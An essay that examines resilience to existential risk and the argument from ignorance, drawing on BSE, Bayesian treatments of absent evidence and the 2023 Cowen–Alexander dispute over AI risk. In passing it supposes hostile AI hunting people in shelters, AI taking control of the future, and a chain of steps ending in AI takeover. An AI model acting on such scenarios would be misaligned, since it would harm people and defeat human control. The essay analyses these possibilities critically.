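Cremer and Kemp think researchers concentrate too much on separate threats. Most books on existential risk have a chapter for each hazard and ask whether it could kill everyone. Specialists in disasters and climate change also look at how vulnerable and exposed people are, what harm the response might do, and how one failure leads to another. A moderate volcanic eruption, for example, could be catastrophic if it hit infrastructure that much of the world depends on.

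Another of their examples is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had been masking would arrive very quickly. A researcher who studied the scheme and the war separately might think the scheme safe and could miss the worst outcome.

They also warn that responses can do harm. One study they cite found that, among natural disasters of similar size and severity, more people died where governments had more emergency powers. The study doesn't establish which caused which, but it is a reason to be careful about giving governments more power as a general protection.

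Cremer and Kemp still want people to study hazards, but they would replace the question "Is this an existential risk?" with how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world. This is probably a better question, but it is harder to answer. They distrust Toby Ord's estimates and expected value calculations about extinction, yet answering their own question also requires an estimate, even if a very rough one.

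In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case about AI. They expect very capable AI to be widely available, including to people who want to misuse it, and point out that users can undo the safety training of models that they can download. They therefore recommend three further kinds of defence:

- monitoring and securing AI systems in case they don't behave as intended
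- protecting likely targets, for example by improving the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure
- making society more resilient, so that less harm follows when the other defences fail

They consider resilience the most neglected defence. That may be changing, since the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the Age of AI* promises $25 billion in the coming years for AI resilience and life sciences combined. It doesn't give the split, and it includes the economic effects of AI under resilience, so the amount for surviving disasters could be much smaller.

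The proposal fits Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier view that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk. Stronger cybersecurity is worth having whether the risk from AI is put at 0.1% or 10%. But someone still has to decide how to divide spending between cybersecurity and other protections, such as emergency food, and people call resilience neglected because they think more money would achieve more there than elsewhere.

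### Does general protection avoid estimates?

The usual examples of general protection help against different things.

| | Dark skies after an eruption, impact or nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food reserves | Feed people until harvests recover | Help people stay at home | Little help |
| Shelters | Help only if stocked for years | Keep some people uninfected | Little help, since the AI could look for them |
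| Faster research | New ways to produce food | Vaccines, but also new pathogens | Better controls, but also more capable AI |

A good refuge from one danger can be a bad refuge from another. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different parts of the world would withstand disasters ranging from pandemics to large cyberattacks, found no place that was resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but it would still need trade and international cooperation. Isolation and self-sufficiency often help, but many qualities that make a place resilient conflict with one another, so people have to decide which disasters matter most.

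Suppose we can afford either food reserves or shelters. Suppose also, to use invented figures, that the food would remove 20% of the extinction risk from dark skies and almost none of the risk from pandemics, while the shelters would remove 5% of the risk from dark skies and 10% of the risk from pandemics. (Shelters might achieve less than this, because isolated peoples and submarine crews already provide some of the same protection.) Food is then the better choice if the extinction risk from dark skies is more than two-thirds of the risk from pandemics.

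If we count nuclear war as a dark-sky danger, pandemics are about 30 times as dangerous as dark skies on Ord's figures, which favours shelters. On the superforecasters' figures, dark skies are about six times as dangerous as pandemics, which favours food. This disagreement makes it hard to choose between the two kinds of general protection, just as it made it hard to rank the dangers.

Faster research raises the same problem, since Clancy's verdict on it depended partly on whose forecasts he used. Even research meant to prevent one danger can create another. Deutsch mentions Carl Sagan's worry that technology for deflecting asteroids could also be used to aim them at the Earth, but he thinks we should develop it anyway, and faster. To judge between them, we have to ask whether a natural impact is more likely than a deliberate one.

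Some dangers need specific measures. A rich, well-organised country with no telescopes might not see an asteroid until it was too late to build a spacecraft. General resources make it easier to build defences quickly, but starting early enough requires anticipating the danger.

### Choosing with rough figures

General protection still has an advantage when estimates are poor, because its value depends less on any one estimate. Suppose a specific measure removes 20% of one danger, while a general measure at the same price removes 4% of every danger, including those nobody has thought of. The general measure removes more risk if the one danger makes up less than a fifth of the total.

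We can often answer that question without good numbers. Nuclear war makes up less than 1% of Ord's total and about 7% of the superforecasters', so both would choose the general measure over one aimed at nuclear war. AI makes up about 60% of Ord's total and 38% of the superforecasters', so both would choose the measure aimed at AI, even though Ord's estimate of AI risk is 26 times theirs. The superforecasters would switch to the general measure only if they thought they had missed enough other dangers to nearly double their total.

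Few real measures help equally against every known danger, let alone unforeseen ones, and we rarely know that one measure is five times as effective as another.

The best general protections are worth paying for even if no existential catastrophe ever comes close to happening. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* calls resilience "threat-agnostic" and predicts that many measures against AI disasters will also help with biological and nuclear ones. Many would also help with ordinary disasters. Faster vaccine production is useful whenever a new strain of flu appears, and power grids that recover quickly are useful after storms. Governments have long records of flu and storms, so they can work out much of the benefit without estimating the chance of extinction.

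But these measures will often be too small for the worst cases. A government that prepares only for ordinary bad harvests might store enough grain for a few months, while a nuclear winter could ruin harvests for years. To justify storing more, the government has to decide that a nuclear winter is likely enough to make the extra grain worth the cost.

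## When a lack of evidence is itself evidence

An official who opposes storing the extra grain might say that nobody has proved that a nuclear war would ruin harvests for years. A colleague might answer that nobody has proved that it wouldn't. Neither of them has given a reason to expect good harvests or bad ones. Logicians call both moves an appeal to ignorance, or *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, and it has two forms:

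- Nobody has proved that the claim is true, so it is false.
- Nobody has proved that the claim is false, so it is true.

A lack of proof for or against a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. Uranium nuclei can split, though nobody had proved it in 1930. An atomic explosion can't set off a runaway reaction in the air, though nobody had proved that when the Manhattan Project began.

The term "argument from ignorance" is older than its use for arguments based on missing evidence. According to Tuzet (2015), the philosopher John Locke was apparently the first to use it. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, quotes the single sentence Locke gave it in 1690, which describes a way of winning a debate. One person offers a proof and demands that the other accept it or "assign a better". For example, I might say that bad air causes the plague and insist that you agree because you can't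 name another cause. The ignorance here is your not knowing a better explanation, rather than a lack of evidence. Locke didn't call this a fallacy. Hinton thinks it can be fair when people have to decide what to do, as when someone asks whether you have a better plan, but that elsewhere it can be a way of making a claim without supporting it.

Modern textbooks define the appeal to ignorance as reasoning from a lack of proof, but their definitions differ. Hinton points out that in one definition the arguer claims that something is true because nobody has disproved it, while in another the arguer only assumes it. Claiming it on those grounds is always a logical mistake, but assuming it may be sensible if the arguer is willing to give up the assumption later.

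### The search condition

A railway timetable that lists no noon train is a good reason to think there isn't one. This inference has the same form as an appeal to ignorance, from "I have no evidence of a noon train" to "there is no noon train". It works because the timetable would almost certainly list the train if it existed. Such an inference must meet the search condition, which is that we would probably have found evidence if the claim were true. Philosophers call the strict version, in which we would certainly know, epistemic closure.

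Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, divides the condition into two parts. The records must be complete, and someone must have searched them properly. An old timetable, or one with pages missing, fails the first part. For the second, Cummings imagines scientists who have blood tests from 10,000 restaurant workers in New York and want to know whether any of them carry hepatitis A. If the scientists check only the 2,500 tests from the north of the city and find nothing, they learn little about the other 7,500 workers.

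The other form of the argument can meet the condition too. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) give the example of a staff picnic in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*. You ask the organiser whether Smith is coming, and she answers that he hasn't said he isn't. Her answer is almost no evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but it settles the question if everybody has. Between these extremes, your confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

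Some philosophers reject all such arguments. Cummings quotes one, Robinson, who wrote in 1971 that ignorance "is a good ground for suspending judgement, but not for taking a side". This is true of someone who hasn't looked at the timetable, but someone who has read all of it knows that a nearly complete list of trains doesn't include one at noon. Hinton says that reasoning from a list known to be complete isn't an argument from ignorance at all, because the person isn't ignorant of anything relevant. That seems to be a dispute about the name, since everyone in it would conclude from the timetable that there is no noon train.

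### How far a probability should fall

Most searches are less reliable than checking a timetable, so we need to know how much it matters when they find nothing. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn used Bayes' theorem to answer this. On their account, the strength of an argument from finding nothing depends on how likely the claim was to begin with, how often the search finds evidence when the claim is true, and how often it finds misleading evidence when the claim is false.

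Suppose there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. A search finds evidence 90% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. Imagine 1,000 dangers like this one, of which 200 are real. The search finds nothing for 20 of the real ones and for 760 of the others. So if it finds nothing, the probability that the danger is real is

20 / (20 + 760) ≈ 2.6%

Now suppose that the search finds evidence only 5% of the time whether the danger is real or not. It finds nothing for 190 of the real dangers and for 760 of the others, and the probability is

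190 / (190 + 760) = 20%

Finding nothing lowers the probability of a claim only if that result is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, apply this to Bertrand Russell's teapot, which supposedly orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. We would have no evidence of the teapot whether or not it was there, so our lack of evidence shouldn't change our minds. We still have excellent reasons to doubt that it exists, such as the difficulty of getting a teapot into orbit, but our failure to see it isn't one of them.

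Even a poor search that finds nothing is some evidence against a danger, provided the search is more likely to find evidence when the danger is real than when it isn't. If the danger starts with a probability of 20%, and a search finds evidence 30% of the time when it is real and 5% when it isn't, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 16%. Ten such searches that all find nothing would lower it to about 1.2%, but only if they succeed or fail independently. If they all miss the danger for the same reason, such as looking too early, the tenth search adds almost nothing to the first.

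Failing to find evidence counts against a claim whenever someone has searched for evidence that was more likely to turn up if the claim were true, as Stephens (2011) shows in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. In such cases the common saying that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used the saying in June 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Inspectors are more likely to find suspicious warehouses in a country that has such weapons, so finding none makes the weapons at least slightly less probable. After the invasion, as Hinton describes, 1,200 inspectors searched Iraq for 15 months and found little of interest, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, accepted that there had been no stockpiles ready for use.

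Stephens cautions that the result shows that the probability should fall but not how far, and that other evidence may outweigh the lack of evidence. People who haven't searched can't use the result. Background knowledge also matters. Unless you are staying with a friend who covers up bear tracks, a lack of tracks in the snow around your cabin means that a bear probably hasn't visited.

Sometimes a missing piece of evidence should make us more confident of a claim. Young and colleagues give the example of a man who says nothing when his partner accuses him of having an affair. If he is reluctant to lie, he is more likely to stay silent when guilty than when innocent. But the presence and absence of the same evidence can't both support a claim. In early 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage on the west coast was the most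 ominous sign of all, because it suggested that a coordinated attack was coming. If sabotage would have made Warren more worried, its absence should have made him less worried.

### What people find convincing

The usual textbook example of the fallacy is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't." Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, call arguments like this weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, explain that this one is so weak because we don't think our tests are any good at detecting ghosts, and we thought ghosts very unlikely in the first place. On this view, an argument of the same form, such as "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects," can be good if enough people have looked.

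Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 paper also tested whether ordinary people judge such arguments in roughly this way. The participants read short dialogues on two topics, in which one character tried to convince another of something, such as that a drug had no side effects. The experiment varied three features of the dialogues:

- whether the argument relied on finding an effect or on failing to find one
- whether there had been one study or 50
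- whether the listener already believed the conclusion weakly or strongly

People found arguments from positive evidence more convincing than arguments from missing evidence. They also found arguments more convincing when they were based on 50 studies rather than one, and when the listener already leaned towards the conclusion. The account predicts all of this if the tests give false alarms less often than they miss a real effect, which Oaksford and Hahn say is common. If we start out 50% sure that the danger is real and use the good search described earlier, finding something makes us about 95% sure that it is real, while finding nothing makes us only about 90% sure that it isn't.

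The evidence is limited, though. Hahn and colleagues admit that two topics are not many, and that the difference between one study and 50 was impossible to miss. So they ran a second experiment with 73 people, who read dialogues about four new topics, including privatised transport and cloning. This time they also varied how reliable the source was. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated arguments from reliable sources 5.6 on average and arguments from unreliable ones 3.2. Positive arguments scored only 0.26 points higher than negative ones, and a stronger prior belief raised ratings by only 0.15, though both differences were in the expected direction. The experiment may also reveal little about missing evidence. In the negative version of the transport dialogue, somebody argued that privatisation was not beneficial, which is different from looking for a benefit and not finding one.

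In another experiment in the same paper, 72 students rated conclusions drawn from a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. They gave 6.2 out of 10 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't say it was missing, but only 4.0 to the argument that the book was missing because the catalogue didn't say it was there. So people don't treat "not disproved, therefore true" as worthless, and they seem to judge it by how good the records are.

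Young and colleagues found similar results for silence. They told 325 people about a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. People took the silence as a sign that the reform hadn't worked, especially if the politician was the finance minister and speaking in a parliament where lying was illegal. A model based on Bayes' theorem predicted the average answers in the eight versions of the story almost perfectly.

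These experiments show that the probabilistic account matches the distinctions most of us already make, which a rule against every argument from missing evidence would not. They can't show that the account is correct, since people might all make the same mistake.

### "No evidence" that BSE could harm people

BSE, or "mad cow disease", slowly destroys the brain. The first cases appeared in British cattle in November 1986. The official BSE Inquiry reported in 2000 that for ten years the government told the public there was no evidence that people could catch it from beef. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary announced that ten young people had contracted a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, probably from BSE. There had been over 80 cases by September 2000.

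In the early years, the lack of human cases was almost no evidence that BSE could not infect people. Scientists already knew that diseases of this type can take years or decades to produce symptoms. Suppose someone in 1988 thought there was a 20% chance that BSE could infect people, and that if it could, there was a 1% chance that doctors would have noticed a case by then. Seeing no cases should have lowered the 20% to about 19.8%. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar answer, because the first human cases were identified more than nine years after the first cases in cows.

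Cummings, in *Protecting the Public's Health during Novel Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, compares BSE with scrapie, a similar brain disease in sheep. British sheep had had scrapie for about 250 years, and people had been eating them all that time. A 15-year study in France and a review of the world's literature, both published in 1987, found no sign that scrapie had ever spread to humans. The lack of evidence that scrapie infects people was therefore a strong argument that it doesn't, while the same argument about BSE was very weak.

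The government's advisers relied on BSE's resemblance to scrapie as well as on the lack of human cases. They reasoned that since scrapie was harmless to people, BSE probably was too. In February 1989 an expert working party reported that the risk to humans "appears remote", as ministers told the UK Parliament. This was a reasonable guess with some evidence behind it, including similar damage in the brains of infected cows and sheep. But later tests that could distinguish between strains showed that BSE was a different disease. So the strong evidence that scrapie was harmless to people supported the same conclusion about BSE only as far as the two diseases were alike.

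The government did take precautions. In July 1988 it banned the cattle feed it suspected of spreading the disease, and in November 1989 it banned the riskiest parts of the cow from human food. The inquiry called such measures sensible but found that they were not always prompt or properly enforced. Many people believed that BSE was no threat to humans, and the inquiry found that this affected how rigorously they carried out the measures. It also found that when new research cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie, officials didn't hide the research, but they never told the public that infection now seemed more likely.

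Cummings defends arguments from ignorance as useful shortcuts when a new disease appears and there is no time to wait for experiments. Her best example from the BSE years is the ban on certain parts of the cow, which scientists could choose quickly by looking at which tissues scrapie infects. But that choice relied on an analogy with scrapie, not on a lack of evidence. The argument from missing human cases did rely on a lack of evidence, and it gave people a reason to relax at the time when it was weakest.

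She also suggests that people without scientific training can judge a "no evidence" statement by asking how many people have been exposed to the supposed danger, for how long, and how thoroughly experts have looked. When England's public health agency said in 2014 that it had found no evidence of harm from fluoride in drinking water, about six million people lived in areas that added it, many schemes had run for over 40 years, and the agency had compared rates of cancer and other conditions in areas with and without it. In December 2011, by contrast, England's chief medical officer said there was no evidence that a French brand of breast implant was especially likely to rupture. Officials had tested the filling for toxicity, but the expert group examining the implants hadn't reported yet. Six months later, the group found that the implants were about two to six times as likely as others to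 rupture or leak.

### Presumptions instead of probabilities

We often can't say how likely a search was to succeed. The philosopher Douglas Walton treated the conclusions of arguments from a lack of evidence as presumptions, which we accept for now and give up if contrary evidence appears. In Hinton's account of Walton's version, the main premise is that if the claim were true, we would know it. We don't know it, so we presume it is false. In the abstract of *Rules for reasoning from knowledge and lack of knowledge* (2006), Walton says that we should judge such arguments partly by how complete our knowledge is.

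Hinton thinks "we would know it" is too vague, because it doesn't say who would know or how. He replaces it with the premise that we could reasonably expect to have reliable evidence if the claim were true. Anyone who hears such an argument should ask whether the evidence really is missing, and whether it is reasonable to expect any. For example, someone might argue that God doesn't exist because there is no evidence for him. A believer can answer that religious experiences are evidence, or that we shouldn't expect physical evidence of a supernatural being. The two sides may not settle the matter by asking these questions, but they can see what they disagree about.

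He also distinguishes between kinds of gap in the records. If a list of football World Cup winners has a blank beside one year, we know something relevant is missing, so we shouldn't conclude that Poland has never won just because it isn't on the list. In other cases we can't tell whether anything is missing. Some searches can never be complete. To prove a drug is perfectly safe, we would have to test it on everyone alive and everyone not yet born, so regulators have to decide how much testing is enough.

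A different school, led by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, judges arguments by the rules of fair discussion. One rule is that whoever makes a claim must defend it if asked. According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), van Eemeren and Grootendorst regard every appeal to ignorance as a fallacy, while Walton accepts some. Hahn and colleagues object that complaining about a shifted burden of proof only labels an argument as bad without explaining why. If missing evidence can be a good reason to believe something, a person who points to it may have met the burden, and we still need to know why it is a bad reason to believe in ghosts.

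Walton's and Hinton's approach is easier to use than Bayes' theorem when nobody has any numbers, and it involves answering much the same questions. Its drawback is that a presumption is either in force or not. After the good search in the earlier example, we would presume that the danger wasn't real, even though there was still a 2.6% chance that it was. That is close enough for a train, but if the danger were a disease that could kill thousands of people, a 2.6% chance might be enough to justify a vaccine.

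### When the stakes decide

Some arguments from ignorance seem sound even though nobody expects to have found evidence. Walton's example is that if you don't know a gun at a firing range is unloaded, you should treat it as loaded. You can't tell from a distance whether a gun is loaded, so the search condition fails, but the advice is still good. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that accounts based only on what we would know can't explain why arguments like this are convincing.

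The presumption of innocence is another case. A court that hasn't seen proof of guilt must acquit, without first having to show that the police would have found proof if the defendant were guilty. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still vote to acquit, because we think convicting an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go.

Hinton denies that the gun example is an argument from ignorance. He says we infer only that the gun might be loaded, not that it is, and then take care. He is right about what we should believe. Someone might sensibly bet that the gun wasn't loaded and still refuse to point it at anyone. But this doesn't weaken the advice, which was always about what to do with the gun.

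These practical arguments depend on which mistake would be worse, so they can favour acting as if the worrying possibility were true, as with the gun, or false, as in court. They also depend on how burdensome caution is. Keeping a gun pointed at the ground is no burden, so even a tiny chance that it is loaded is reason enough. Banning parts of the cow from food cost farmers and meat companies money, so the government needed some reason to think BSE might infect people, but it didn't need a human case. It could have told the public that it was banning those parts because nobody yet knew whether people could catch BSE.

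## Is the argument an appeal to ignorance?

The accusation that the argument is an appeal to ignorance comes mainly from a 2023 dispute about AI. Tyler Cowen started it with *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He wrote that most Americans have lived all their lives without truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring some. Nobody had any real idea what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to when they were new. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" and wrote that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He called extinction by AI a distant possibility, like every other future we might imagine. He also distrusted the way people come to believe in it. He thinks they become more pessimistic the longer they argue about it, because it is easier to describe how everything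 could be destroyed than how it could hold together.

Cowen expected readers to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He answered that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so staying on the ground isn't an option. He would rather have the benefits of AI, which may include help with other existential risks, than leave its development to China. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he supported research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and had funded some of it.

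In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it will be fine". He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but nobody would find that reassuring. Alexander then considered three other things Cowen might mean.

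Cowen might be arguing that because hardly anything has ever come close to killing everyone, we should assume that AI won't either unless we have strong evidence that it will. But we have no earlier starships to judge from, and for AI the estimate depends on which past cases we choose. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

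Or Cowen might be counting scenarios. The aliens could be missionaries, scientists, or traders looking for uranium. If we can think of 100 possibilities and they kill us in only one, the chance that they kill us seems to be 1%. But as with the principle of indifference, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

Finally, Cowen might be assuming that anything unproved has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. As he tells it, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, but nobody had yet done a study.

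Only the assumption that unproved means impossible is an appeal to ignorance in the textbook sense. Counting scenarios is an arithmetic mistake, and reasoning from past cases is a respectable method that gives no clear answer here. Cowen's wording is closest to counting scenarios, since he calls extinction distant because every other future is distant too.

The starship example is a good reply to anyone who feels safe because they don't know what will happen. It is less useful for deciding how much to worry about AI, because we would know the alarming fact that the starship's builders had technology far beyond ours. The two sides disagree about whether AI will put us in a similar position.

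The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Cowen that the danger doesn't depend on any specific scenario. If people build something that is faster and more intelligent than they are and can copy itself, he expects it to take control of the future, and he thinks most of the ways this could turn out would be bad for us. Similarly, you can predict that a grandmaster will beat you at chess without predicting any of the moves. If Mowshowitz is right, it doesn't help to say that each detailed story about AI is unlikely, because each detailed story in which people stay in charge is unlikely too.

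### Does Cowen infer safety from uncertainty?

Cowen appeals to ignorance when he calls extinction a distant possibility. His essay supports a low probability mainly by arguing that nobody can predict the future, but if the future is that unpredictable, the probability could just as easily be high. He also makes a long-term prediction himself when he says he expects the good that AI does to considerably outweigh the bad.

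Cowen's conclusion that we should go ahead rests instead on a comparison. Every option is uncertain, and going ahead at least brings benefits. This can be a good argument even if the danger is large. Mowshowitz imagines, without endorsing the numbers, that humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it instead. America should then go ahead, even though the risk would still be 50%. But if slowing down would cut the risk to 20%, the same comparison would favour slowing down. So unless the risk is small, Cowen has to show that holding back wouldn't make us much safer.

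He has since argued for this more directly. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, he warned that the government may be tempted to slow AI, but that America's enemies won't do the same. Later that year, when a friend asked what could stop AI or slow it significantly, Cowen answered, "Not much." These are mostly claims about near-term politics and business, and they are consistent with his agnosticism because he accepts that people can make short-term predictions. Mowshowitz replies that if we have to fly eventually, we can still work on airline safety first and build a better plane. Cowen must partly agree, since funding alignment research would have little point if nobody could affect how AI turns out.

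Cowen doesn't usually claim that AI is safe. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, which is weaker than saying it won't. According to the Cato Institute, he also signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

In August 2026 Cowen came closer to claiming that AI is safe, but for a different reason. He asked in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) why people who fear AI don't buy put options, which pay off when share prices crash. They could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them as insurance. He suspected that they don't because, deep down, they sense that "it really won't be that bad after all". He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it will kill everyone. For Chivers, a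 bet against the market would therefore probably lose money, and winning it would be pointless in the worst case. Cowen replied that many disasters would get bad enough to crash the market well before everyone died.

This is an argument from missing evidence, so it meets the search condition only if people who sincerely feared an AI catastrophe would buy the options. Suppose someone thinks there is about a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and that a third of catastrophes would crash the market early enough for them to cash in. Ignoring ordinary crashes, a one-year option would pay off about once in 300 years, so it would have to return 300 times its price to break even. A sincere pessimist could easily decide not to buy it. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* adds that people can bet on milder dangers, for example by buying shares in cyber-security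 companies, but that more extreme ones are hard to price. The missing purchases are therefore weak evidence about what worried people believe, and even weaker evidence about the danger from AI.

### Three versions of the argument

"Nobody has identified a danger, so there is none" fits the definition of the fallacy. None of the three steps supports this inference, and step 1 undermines it. If nobody could have identified the danger in advance, we would have failed to identify it whether or not it existed, so our failure is not evidence either way. The inference works only for dangers that people can detect, such as large asteroids after a thorough survey of the sky, and so only where step 1 is false or doesn't matter.

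One can argue that AI is safe without appealing to ignorance. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, listed five things that would all have to happen for AI to take over, starting with somebody building AI as capable as people and ending with friendly AI systems failing to stop hostile ones. The reader gave them probabilities of 95%, 65%, 20%, 50% and 15%, which multiply to about 1%, then lowered this further, partly because detailed predictions about the distant future have a bad record. Another reader objected that disaster could happen in many ways and that many companies could cause it. Each of these numbers is open to dispute, but they are reasons to think the danger is small.

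"Nobody has a justified estimate, so nobody has a justified ranking" is not an appeal to ignorance, because it is a claim about justification rather than about how dangerous anything is, and a belief without good reasons is unjustified. But the premise is false for natural dangers, since the long survival of our species justifies an upper limit on the risk they pose. The conclusion also doesn't always follow, because ranges too rough to count as estimates can still justify ranking one danger above another. The argument depends mostly on step 2 and on the inference from step 2 to step 3.

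This version can still rely on ignorance in two places. The first is the claim that nobody *can* estimate a danger because nobody has done so yet. That is an appeal to ignorance unless people have tried hard enough that they would probably have found a good method if one existed, or unless someone explains why no method could work. Popper tried to explain this for the growth of knowledge, and Narayanan and Kapoor tried for AI. The second is in how people use the conclusion. If an official leaves a danger out of a budget because nobody can estimate its probability, the official is treating that probability as zero.

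Some recent critics avoid both mistakes. In September 2026, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* said that people who give probabilities of human extinction have no framework for doing so, but also described a recent warning as "not something to laugh off". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is equally scornful of the numbers but still calls on companies and governments to deal with the ways people could misuse AI. It does rely on missing evidence when it says there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. It says all the high-profile incidents happened in tests of models still in training. This is a fair point about the systems people use now, but it is weaker evidence about more capable systems that nobody has built yet, just as the lack of human cases in 1988 was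 little evidence about whether BSE could infect people.

"Nobody can foresee the danger, so we should prepare for anything" is not an appeal to ignorance either. People who say this think something bad is likely enough to be worth preparing for. Their conclusion depends mostly on the extra premise that the preparations would help against whatever comes. They would be appealing to ignorance if they believed this premise only because nobody can name a danger for which food stores or faster research would be useless. But it is easy to name dangers that food stores would do little against.

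### "It can't be ruled out"

People who worry about a danger can make the opposite mistake of treating a claim as true, or at least likely, because nobody has disproved it. For example, they might say that nobody has shown that AI won't kill everyone, so preventing that must come first.

Radical agnosticism can also lead to the conclusion that doom is likely. Mowshowitz points out that if we were truly agnostic about the future, we might consider every possible arrangement of matter, and very few of those contain anything we value. A reader of AI as Normal Technology concluded that total uncertainty makes doom very likely. But an outcome can be rare among possible arrangements and still be likely. Very few arrangements contain a kitchen, for example, yet you can expect yours to be there in the morning. Mowshowitz doesn't depend on this argument, since he worries mainly because more capable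 things tend to take over from less capable ones.

A more careful argument starts from uncertainty about which method of estimation to trust. In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell considers several, such as extrapolating from human history, asking experts, or judging the arguments directly. He doesn't know which is best, so he gives some credence to each. Suppose you are 80% confident in a method that puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 0.01%, and 20% confident in one that puts it at 10%. Your overall estimate is

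0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2%

Nearly all of this comes from the method you trust less. Yetter-Chappell leans towards about 1% and thinks anything from 0.1% to 5% is reasonable, though he admits that these numbers are basically made up. He thinks this justifies some spending on existential risk, though not 99.9% of the world's resources, much as we pay for safety engineers at a nuclear power plant that will almost certainly never have a disaster.

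The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the 20% still needs a defence. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, complains that people who care about the far future often don't give one. His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is very high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. If the risk instead stayed at 10% every century, humanity would last only about ten more centuries on average, so surviving this one would gain us far less than the millions of years people often hope for. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is implausible and that nobody has supported it with enough evidence. Yetter-Chappell had written that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

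Thorstad replies that anyone can invent claims with high stakes. For example, someone could claim that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. We would have to take this claim seriously if the only test were that nobody can rule it out. But at most 100 incompatible stories about the future can have a 1% chance each, and we could easily invent thousands, so most of them must have much lower probabilities. The probabilities also shrink quickly when a project depends on several unlikely claims. If a project is worthwhile only if two independent claims are true, and each has a 1% chance, the chance that both are true is 1 in 10,000, and with a dozen such claims it is 1 in 10^24.

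Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments under Thorstad's post that he had only been explaining how expected value works. Thorstad's published paper had called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive", as if that were enough to dismiss it. Yetter-Chappell also thought the carols were far less credible than the time of perils. Each has a good point against the other, since it would be an appeal to ignorance either to dismiss the time of perils because nobody has established it or to give it a 1% probability because nobody has refuted it. They still disagree about how plausible the time of perils is, which the carols example can't settle.

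The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere possibility arguments" for arguments that draw a conclusion from the bare fact that an action might have some effect. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* proposes dealing with them by first looking for possibilities that point the other way and then evaluating those scientifically. For example, AI might kill everyone, but it might also help us stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. Unless we have a reason to take one of these possibilities more seriously, they give us no grounds for either building AI or banning it. Hansson agrees with much of step 1, since he thinks attempts to predict the effects of new technologies have been futile, but he takes this as a reason to study alternative futures systematically.

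In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander gives a reason of this sort. Critics pointed out in 2022 that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two others. Its successor could, and by 2026 an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander expects AI to keep improving until it is smarter than people, and says nobody has a compelling argument that progress will stop just short of that. Alone, that last point would be an appeal to ignorance, but the record of steady improvement supports it. The trend is evidence that AI will become very powerful. To conclude that it must take priority over other dangers, we would also need reason to think that powerful AI would be hard to control and that we can do something about it.

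### Who has to prove what?

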